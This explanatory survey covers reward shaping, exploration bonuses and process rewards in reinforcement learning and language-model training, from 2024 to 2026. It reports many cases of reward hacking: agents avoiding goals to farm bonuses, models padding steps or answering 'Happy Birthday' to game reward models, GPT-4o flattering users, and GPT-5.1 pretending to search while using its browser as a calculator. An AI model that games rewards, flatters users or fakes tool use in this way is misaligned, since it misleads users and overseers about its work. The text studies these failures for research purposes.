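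For comparison, another agent received a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls (using natural logarithms), which rewards variety. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per pull and no bonus. Pulling ten different levers in turn, including the right one, earns an average task reward of 1 per pull but a bonus of 23 per pull. The agent kept switching between the right lever and others, and this bonus never runs out.

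Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The agent loses 1 at every step, and the episode ends after 200 steps or when the car reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues tried three rewards based on the car's horizontal distance from the bottom:

- When they paid for the distance itself, the car soon climbed higher but then learned to avoid the goal. They paid 4 per unit of distance, so any step spent more than 0.25 units from the bottom earned more than it cost, and reaching the goal ended the income.
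- When they used the distance as an ordinary potential, the agent did not learn to avoid the goal, but the shaping did not help it learn either. The car has to roll back to gain speed, and it gave up reward each time it did.
- When they used the record distance so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus. Rolling back does not lower a record, and staying up on the slope does not raise it.

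The record also needed a correction at the end of an episode. Once the record stops rising, the potential-based reward is a small penalty at every step, so an agent could avoid later penalties by finishing early. The researchers therefore added all the remaining penalties to the last step.

They rebuilt the 2017 curiosity reward in a similar way. The original reward combines the unfamiliarity of what the agent sees with the chance to improve its model. They turned unfamiliarity into an ordinary potential, equal to the error of a frozen model on the current state. They turned the chance to improve into a potential that only rises, based on the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching random pictures cannot keep raising that accuracy, and no policy gains from staying in states where the frozen model's error is high.

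The test was a row of eight states with the task reward at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent could "watch TV", which moved it at random between them. When the original curiosity reward had a large enough weight, the agent reliably watched TV and collected almost no task reward. With the rebuilt version, the agent reached the task reward sooner than with no bonus. This supports the claim that the rebuilt version resists the TV. It is weaker evidence that the bonus speeds up exploration, because the researchers wrote the frozen model by hand and gave it larger errors in the half of the row that contained the reward.

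### Whether the best policy should stay the same

Keeping the best policy unchanged matters only if the agent can get close to it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) had proposed a different standard, modeled on evolution, by which a good reward leads the agent to high fitness, on average, across the environments it may meet. Lidayan and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that the best reward depends on what those environments have in common and on the properties of the learner.

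An example with a path beside a pit shows why the learner matters. The short route to an exit takes six moves, four of them along the edge, and a safe route takes eight. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the exit, the short route is worth 0.59 and the safe one 0.48. If the agent sometimes explores by moving at random, and each move along the edge has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, the short route is worth only about 0.39, ignoring other delays.

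Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will always choose the best action from now on, so the agent still prefers the short route and keeps falling in. Potential-based shaping cannot change that preference in the long run. A penalty of 0.05 for each move along the edge helps because it changes the best policy. It lowers the apparent value of the short route from 0.59 to 0.42, so the agent takes the safe route and earns more task reward than before.

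Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made this argument for any agent with limited computing power, which includes every practical one. They treated the agent's internal reward as a design choice and judged it by how well the resulting behavior served the designer's goals. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Sorg also distinguished reward that defines the task from reward that leaves "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. If the designer judges the agent by the task reward, the reward used for learning need not define the same task.

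Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, called the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited resources because they showed only that helpful reward functions exist. Finding one may take many training runs. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed adjusting the reward gradually while the agent acts, so that the search can use the agent's experience.

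Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, combined shaping rewards with novelty-based exploration and proved that certain choices reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. In their experiments, agents needed less experience and did not perform worse in the end.

The argument for a reward that changes the best policy is strongest when the agent's limits are permanent, as with a robot that will always plan only a few moves ahead, and the designer can measure task performance well enough to choose between rewards. Designers have the strongest reason to leave the best policy unchanged when training will continue until the agent is very good, or when someone may later give the same reward to a better learner. For example, if the agent beside the pit stopped making random moves, the penalty would still keep it on the safe route, where it would earn 0.48 instead of 0.59.

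## Exploration bonuses in language-model training, 2024 to 2026

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. For math problems and other tasks with checkable answers, developers have the model write several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A standard algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

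A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

The *advantage*, A, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. If one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training method can only reinforce answers the model happens to write. Suppose a model solves a problem with one approach 30% of the time and with another, equally good approach 1% of the time. The first approach appears in 94% of groups of eight answers and the second in only 8%, so most updates strengthen only the first. Over many updates, the model settles on a few ways of answering.

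The loss of variety shows up when a model gets many tries at a problem. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that GRPO raised the share of problems a model solved within a few tries but lowered the share it solved within a few hundred. In *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model that wrote database queries solved 94.6% of one set of tasks within 16 tries before training and 82.9% afterwards, although its accuracy on the first try rose from 69.0% to 74.7%. Researchers returned to exploration bonuses to try to keep the accuracy without losing the variety.

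### Text as a source of noise

A math problem has no equivalent of the noisy television. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so nothing outside the model is random. But the model writes its own observations and can fill them with noise. For example, it could write a new ten-digit string in every answer, since there are ten billion of them.

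A bonus for *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the model itself considered the words it wrote, shows how much this could be worth. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token before writing it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If the model picked its tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, B is 10.8, while a correct answer earns a task reward of 1. This bonus would not fade either. It measures the randomness of the model's own choices, so a model that had learned to write random tokens would still earn 10.8 for each answer, much as the agent in the maze could keep earning a bonus by tossing its coin.

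*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a perplexity bonus but warned that, in its raw form, the bonus might lead a model to write low-quality answers with high perplexity, or keep it from settling on a good way of answering. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) reported the problem with a different bonus, random network distillation applied to the model's internal activity. Giving this bonus to every answer made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage".

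Tuyls and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem without any training. They used a novelty measure to pick a few varied answers from a large pool, which usually made it quicker to find a correct one. The method did not help when they had generated the pool at a high *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel but were no more likely to be correct.

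Counting visits can also fail because different answers are counted as the same, the opposite of the problem with a screen of random pixels, where nearly every image is new. Dai and colleagues first tried sorting answers into bins according to a numerical summary of their content, with a bonus of 1/√n for the nth answer in a bin. Most answers landed in the same few bins. The summaries did not distinguish one line of reasoning from another, so the bonus did little to encourage the model to try a different one.

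### Limiting the size of the bonus

Dai and colleagues kept the perplexity bonus but capped it at a fraction of the task reward:

r′ = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

They set κ to 3 and α to 1, and reduced the weight ω during training. If ω is 1 and the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.33 in total. A wrong one earns between −1 and −0.67, so it can never earn more than a correct one. The bonus reaches its cap when the typical probability of an answer's tokens falls to about 0.72, and less probable text earns no larger bonus.

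The cap limits the incentive to write strange text but does not remove it, because a model that cannot solve a problem still gets a higher reward for a strange wrong answer than for a plain one. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, the cap on their bonus would be 0/3 = 0 and the incentive would disappear, so the incentive depends on an apparently arbitrary choice of scale.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the cap. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and seven have a total reward of −0.9 while a stranger one has −0.67. The strange answer then gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get without a bonus. A smaller cap would not change this, because the division rescales any remaining differences.

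Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified form of training, their exploration bonus lowers the probability of confident mistakes more than that of hesitant ones, and favors the less familiar of two correct answers. On four sets of math problems, the bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%.

That gain depended on removing the bonus in time. With a constant weight, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Gradual reductions gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and the best result came from keeping the bonus strong early and then dropping it abruptly. But in Montezuma's Revenge, fading the bonus ruined the agent's performance, probably because the agent still needed the bonus to find any points, while a language model already solves some of its training problems without one.

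Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that should shrink by itself. Some training algorithms use a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. They gave the critic several output layers, trained each on a different part of the data, and used the spread of their predictions as the bonus. Random text should soon earn little bonus, because all the layers will learn to predict that it leads to a wrong answer. The spread did shrink during training, and the researchers did not need to reduce the bonus's weight. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5% with four output layers but barely changed with two.

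Zhang and colleagues returned to counting, with a method that needs no bins. Each time the model reaches a state, the method draws a random list of 1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the list from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of all the lists drawn for that state. After n visits, the square of each entry in that average is about 1/n, so the method can estimate the count from the size of the network's output. Because similar states get similar outputs, it can estimate a count even for text the model has never written.

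The highest estimates fell on unusual lines of reasoning, but also on technical terms and on computer code that had no use in the problem. The researchers therefore added three filters. The first keeps the 30% of tokens with the largest bonuses in each answer, and the second discards isolated tokens. The third removes whatever the designer considers noise, such as needless code, repetition and rare characters. The filtered bonus, E, then changes the advantage within fixed limits:

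A′ = min(A + γE, 1.5A) if A ≥ 0

A′ = min(A + γE, 0.5A) if A < 0

γ is the bonus's weight. The bonus can strengthen the push toward a correct answer by up to half or weaken the push away from a wrong one by up to half, but it cannot reverse either. Because these limits apply after dividing by the standard deviation, they also close the gap in the perplexity method. When all the answers are wrong, A and A′ are both 0.

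| Training of a 7-billion-parameter math model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO, no bonus | 40.5% |
| Count bonus with all three filters | 42.2% |
| Without the first two filters | 41.2% |
| Without the noise filter | 38.9% |

Without the noise filter, the bonus did more harm than good, even with its size still limited. The filter works only against noise the designer anticipated. The bonus also had a limited effect on variety. The model trained with it solved 85.6% of the database tasks within 16 tries, which recovered less than a quarter of what training had lost.

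Tuyls and colleagues used a bonus that cannot exceed 1 before weighting. They summarize each answer as a list of numbers, h, taken from the model's internal activity, and calculate

F = hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. If seven of eight answers have identical summaries and the eighth points in an unrelated direction, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets about 1. The formula therefore works like a visit count within the group.

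Wrong answers earn this bonus too, and the method starts over with each batch, so a model that wrote different nonsense each time would keep looking new. In the experiments, the benefits outweighed this risk. On a set of competition problems, the model trained with the bonus solved as many within 80 tries as a model trained with plain GRPO did within 256. With many tries, it also matched or beat the original model, which the plain GRPO model did not, but it was slightly less accurate with few tries.

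### Paying only for correct answers

A simpler protection is to give no bonus to wrong answers. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare a numerical summary of each answer, z, with summaries z′ of other answers to the same problem:

F = 1 − max cos(z, z′) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 for two summaries that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a correct answer gets a larger bonus the further it is from its nearest neighbor. The researchers add γF to the advantage after dividing by the standard deviation. A group of eight correct answers, which would otherwise provide no training signal, therefore trains the model to prefer the less common ones.

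This removes the incentive to write strange wrong answers, whatever the bonus's weight. On six sets of math problems, the bonus alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems it solved within 16 tries from 66.4% to 70.6%. When Hu and colleagues also restarted failed attempts from promising halfway points, these figures rose to 52.0% and 73.2%.

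But a rule that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one does not guarantee that the most accurate policy earns the most. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus γ times its novelty, and a wrong one earns nothing. A familiar method that is correct 80% of the time and has no novelty earns 0.8 on average. An unusual method that is correct 30% of the time and has a novelty of 0.4 earns 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 with γ = 1. With γ = 5 it earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so a model trained on this reward would switch to the unusual method even though it is usually wrong.

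Hu and colleagues varied the weight while keeping the restarts, and the largest value did serious damage:

| Weight γ | Average accuracy | Solved within 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Punjwani and Goldblum also gave their novelty bonus only to correct answers, but it still made their model's mistakes more varied. On competition problems that each have a single right answer, the original 1.7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 8.9 different final answers per problem. After training, it produced 12.6 with a bonus weight of 0.5 and 23.6 with a weight of 2. At most one answer per problem can be right, so the increase came mostly from wrong answers.

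The checking program looks only at the final answer, so a model could solve a problem in its usual way and add irrelevant text to make the solution look new. Measures of novelty differ in how much they would reward this. When Hu and colleagues counted unfamiliar four-word sequences instead of comparing summaries of whole answers, accuracy was only a point lower, but the share of problems solved within 16 tries fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. They attribute the difference to paraphrases, which can use new words for the same reasoning.

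### A separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum go further and apply the novelty bonus only to a separate copy of the model they mean to use. This copy, the explorer, trains with the bonus for correct answers. A filter then discards any of its answers that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in all. The other copy, the student, learns to imitate these answers and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. Another round can start from the student.

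The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of math problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| DAPO for four times as long | 47.3% | 63.6% | 30.9% |
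| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

Adding the bonus directly made all three models slightly worse at math than training with DAPO alone did. It also left them modestly worse than before this training on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for math answers covers only a small part of a model's knowledge, so training on it neither reveals nor repairs damage elsewhere. The student avoided these losses.

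This design completely removes the incentive for the student, because none of its answers earn a bonus. The student could still pick up bad habits by imitation, which the filter is meant to prevent. For instance, keeping only the shortest correct answer removes solutions padded with irrelevant text. Both parts of the student's training mattered. On one set of competition problems, the full procedure scored 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO alone. Imitating unfiltered answers before the final training scored 49.8%, as did imitating filtered answers without the final training.

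The two studies from 2026 reached opposite results on whether a bonus for correct answers helps when the model receives it directly. With Qwen3-1.7B, Hu and colleagues found a gain of 4 points, while Punjwani and Goldblum found a loss of about half a point. Hu and colleagues compared each answer only with other answers to the same problem and added the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation. Punjwani and Goldblum measured novelty against everything the explorer had written and added the bonus before dividing. The studies also used very different batch sizes, and neither tested which of these differences caused the opposite results.

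### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Some training methods do the reverse and reward a model for confidence, which is attractive when no correct answers are available. One version treats the most common answer in a group as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. Another rewards low perplexity, which amounts to the perplexity bonus with its sign changed.

Training on the majority vote can improve a model's accuracy at first. Suppose the model's most common answer is correct on 70% of problems, where it gives that answer 60% of the time, and wrong on the other 30%, where it gives the correct answer 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 51%. Training makes the most common answer more common on every problem, until the model is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has not learned to solve anything new.

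After that, the reward does nothing to maintain the gain in accuracy. A model that answers "0" to every question is perfectly consistent, so it earns the full reward. On problems where a model's answers still vary, switching to a stock answer raises the reward. Accuracy can then collapse while the reward stays at its maximum. Stopping early would preserve the improvement, but the designer needs some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

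A reward for confidence could also begin as a reasonable stand-in for correctness and lose that connection during training. Dai and colleagues tracked perplexity during ordinary GRPO training, which rewarded correctness. Early on, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but the difference shrank and eventually vanished, which they call *calibration collapse*. Their perplexity bonus prevented this, whereas a reward for confidence would create the opposite incentive.

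A model can also make its text predictable without solving anything, for example by repeating one phrase until every next word is almost certain. Similarly, agents rewarded for accurate predictions sat in front of a blank wall because the view was easy to predict.

### Whether a bonus is necessary

A bonus may add little when a model already tries many approaches. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. The hardest questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. In one version, the model earned an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of texts that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved.

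The original model solved 77 of 100 hard questions when given 64 tries at each. It solved 81 after training without the bonus and 78 after training with it. However, a memory conflict on a shared computer interrupted the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000, and Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative only. The run without the bonus had reached only 78 at step 850, so the missing steps could account for the whole difference.

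The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve new problems without an exploration bonus. Zhai and colleagues suggest that their bonus could not help much because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that these bonuses do not reward curiosity at all. The paper, co-written by Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards in 1991, argues that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through experience, choose actions it expects to improve them, and retain what it learns. Producing more varied answers meets none of these conditions. The paper gives the perplexity bonus as an example of a signal with the wrong target, since it depends on the model's own words and not on anything the environment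 does.

The criticism applies more to perplexity than to the spread of a critic's predictions, since the critic predicts whether an answer will be correct. It also doesn't address whether a bonus raises scores, and several of these bonuses did. The distinction matters more for an agent doing research than for one solving a math problem, where there is little environment to predict apart from the checking program. In an example from Amayuelas and colleagues, an agent investigating a new material keeps several hypotheses about it and runs the experiment that best distinguishes them. A perplexity bonus would reward the same agent for describing the material in unusual words, whatever the experiment found.

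## Rewards for steps, tool use and style in language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model may write several pages of reasoning before answering, and checking only the answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Developers therefore tried adding a *process reward* for each intermediate step. They also rewarded qualities that answer checkers don't measure, such as a pleasant style. Models learned to collect both kinds of reward without doing what the developers wanted, first in research experiments and then in ChatGPT.

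### Steps that add nothing

People cannot grade every step of every solution during training, so a second neural network, the *process reward model*, gives each step a score, often between 0 and 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained such a network without human graders. They cut solutions off after each step, had another model complete each one eight times, and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Under this method, an empty remark such as "Step done" counts as a correct step, because it does not stop the other model from completing the solution.

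They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step also earned its score. The model began to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and later wrote steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These five steps contain no mathematics, but together they earned 4.78, almost as much as a correct answer. The emoji scored only 0.20, but the model could increase its total by adding more steps with positive scores, and the whole response earned 146.42.

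The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before this training. Rewarding only correct answers raised that to 30.6%, while adding the process reward lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Gao and colleagues also tried a network that estimates whether the whole solution is correct. It made no difference, probably because the checking program already supplied that information exactly.

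### Paying for the difference between steps

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Let c_k be the score of step k. The remedy they call Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

F_k = min(c_k − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so padding a solution cannot raise its total. The other remedy, Delta, pays the difference between a step's score and the next step's score:

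F_k = c_k − c_(k+1)

Under Delta, the next-to-last step earns its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. In a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, those steps earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, for a total of 0.9. Inserting ten trivial steps after the first, each with a score of 0.95, would raise the plain process reward by 9.5 but leave the Delta total at 0.9, because the inserted scores cancel.

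The sum telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, but it leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes, instead of the potential of a fixed starting state. The 1999 guarantee therefore does not cover Delta, and a model could gain by opening with a line that scores well. That gain is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

Delta also leaves the model a reason to put off finishing. The training algorithm evaluates each step by the total reward from that step onward, which under Delta equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The last step has no score of its own, so the algorithm favors writing another trivial step with a positive score over ending the solution. Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage because no clipped score is above zero.

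| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus process reward (after one pass) | 11.2% |
| Plus process reward with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus process reward with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus process reward with both | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the damage, but the process reward then added little to accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained six models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, using the process reward with both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models always chose the likeliest word. The gains were somewhat larger, up to 1.8 points, when the models chose words with some randomness.

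More familiar ways of discouraging needlessly long solutions were less reliable. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand and compared the rewards. The padded version could still receive a higher reward than the original when each step carried a fixed penalty, or when the total reward was divided by the number of steps.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Developers also use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions, usually judging each by its lowest-scoring step because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, pointed out that training adds up the scores instead, and proposed using the minimum there too. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the worst step's score, and later steps have a return of zero.

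When a 7-billion-parameter language model was trained on the ordinary sum of a process reward model's scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model's average accuracy on five sets of math problems fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80. The reward model gave high scores to opening remarks that planned the solution and low scores to mistakes in the solution, so the language model could raise its total by planning without solving the problem.

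Using the minimum step score kept training stable for more than 200 updates. At about update 270, however, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer math problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A model can raise the minimum by leaving steps out, though not by adding them. If the worst line of a ten-step solution scores 0.8 and a greeting scores 0.95, the greeting gets the higher reward. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes the steps in order, so it scores the greeting without any information about whether more steps will follow. They saw this failure in every run that relied on process rewards alone.

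When comparing a model's answers to the same problem, Cheng and colleagues at first subtracted a fixed amount from an answer's score for every step, based on the average step in the other answers. This penalized answers with more steps even when their total scores were equal, so the model learned to put its entire solution into one step. Spreading the subtraction over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

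Their most successful remedy for the empty answers was to check the final answer on a tenth of the problems. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter math model under each reward.

| Reward | Four other sets, average | AMC 2023 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| Process reward only | 45.4% | 60.0% |
| Process reward, plus checked answers on a tenth of problems | 46.0% | 82.5% |

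Almost all of the combination's advantage came from one competition. The figures also come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened to the process-only model later. The stronger evidence for checking some answers is that training stayed stable. Models trained with process rewards did learn faster, needing only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

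Checking answers did not fully prevent exploitation either. In one run with the process reward doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried counting such answers as wrong, but the model then repeated itself in ways their detector missed. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists similar failures, along with correct answers reached through incorrect steps.

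### Rewarding progress, or only the answer

Both Gao's and Cheng's reward models score a step for being correct, and a correct step may still be useless. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur and colleagues, argues that the reward should instead measure how much a step changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer:

F = (chance after the step) − (chance before it)

Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of reaching the correct answer. A useful step raises the chance to 60% and gets a reward of 0.3. An empty remark leaves it at 60% and gets no reward. A mistake that lowers it to 10% gets a reward of -0.5, and correcting the mistake brings it back to 60% and gets a reward of 0.5. Finishing with the correct answer raises the chance from 60% to 100% and gets a reward of 0.4. The rewards add up to 0.7, which is 1 for the correct answer minus the starting chance of 0.3.

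If the chances are exact, this bonus is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the chance of success as the potential. The final potential is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, although the theorem normally requires it to be zero. The bonuses therefore add up to the task reward minus a constant and cannot change which policy is best. In practice, a trained network estimates the chances, and if it also scores the finished solution, the model can gain reward by ending on something the network overrates.

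The chances of success should come from a separate model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. One reason is that a model that nearly always fails would still nearly always fail after a good step, so its own chances would barely change. Their search through possible solutions was over 8% more accurate when guided by a network that judges progress than by one that judges only the outcome, and it used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

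The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process rewards for the model that made this kind of training widely known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because models had exploited them in large-scale training and retraining them to keep up would take a great deal of computation. Instead, rules checked the answers and the format. The company had tried process rewards early on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it also found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and that intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness.

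Training with only rule-based rewards raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's first reasoning model on a set of competition problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can therefore learn to reason well without process rewards, though good ones might still have helped.

### Potentials for language-model agents

An agent that searches the web or edits files over dozens of turns waits longer for a final reward than a model solving a math problem, so several papers in 2026 returned to potential-based shaping. This method fits poorly with GRPO, which gives a whole answer a single advantage. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards for an answer add up to minus the potential of the question. Every answer in a group starts from the same question, so they all receive the same total. GRPO removes that total when it subtracts the group's average, so the shaping has no effect.

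*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by keeping the potential at the end. Its potential is a score for reasoning quality, set to zero for the question, so the sum is the score of the finished response. The intermediate steps therefore do not need to be scored. But the model influences the final score, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply to the sum by itself. Whether the best policy stays the same depends on how the training reward combines the score with correctness.

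The alternative is to reward individual tokens, so that shaping can affect which parts of an answer training strengthens. *Length Value Model* (2026) derives the potential from a network that predicts response length. It recommends training this network beforehand and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee does not apply directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) also ties the guarantee to a fixed potential. This may be stricter than necessary, since Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result allows potentials to change. If developers update the network only between batches of answers, the rewards within each answer still telescope.

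Other work uses a language model to design rewards for a different agent. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) converts the language model's feedback into a potential. It contrasts this with Text2Reward and Eureka, two earlier systems whose rewards are not potential-based and can change the best policy when the language model misinterprets the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a one-time bonus at a milestone as less risky than a bonus at every step, but does not try to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

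### Three habits in ChatGPT

These guarantees assume that the task reward is correct. Nobody has an exact reward for a helpful or well-written reply, so chatbot developers combine several imperfect ones. DeepSeek rewarded its model for reasoning in a single language, knowingly accepting slightly lower performance to make the text easier to read. It also limited a reward based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in its final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In three cases, OpenAI discovered the drawbacks of its rewards only after release.

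In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. One change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the results of its other tests looked good. Users complained within days, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Since the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

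GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. In December, OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web. If a reward depends only on using the browser, the model receives as much for doing a sum there as for a real search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies the behavior, known as calculator hacking, as reward hacking. It was the most frequent misaligned behavior OpenAI measured in its comparison of GPT-5 models.

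OpenAI later showed that an automated search through GPT-5.1's test replies would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. The test, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI added the behavior to the kinds of deception it estimates before a release, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as using the calculator "to Avoid Citations".

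Deception as a whole became less common after GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which counts everything from invented citations to reward hacking, gives a rate in real use of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But calculator hacking persisted, and Williams and colleagues measured it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. They forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, their largest error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test system and the real one, which is plausible because a model may not misuse a browser in a test where the browser works differently.

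The third habit was harmless but easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and OpenAI noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

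OpenAI then compared training responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nobody had intended to reward these words, which were one way of sounding playful.

### How a rewarded habit spreads

Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was told to be nerdy. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that instruction. Unlike an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state, a language model uses the same network in every conversation, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

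Reusing the model's own writing probably spread the habit further. Developers often train later models to imitate responses that a model produced during reinforcement learning. Once goblins were common in those responses, imitation made them more common still, even without a reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5 this way, along with unexplained mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

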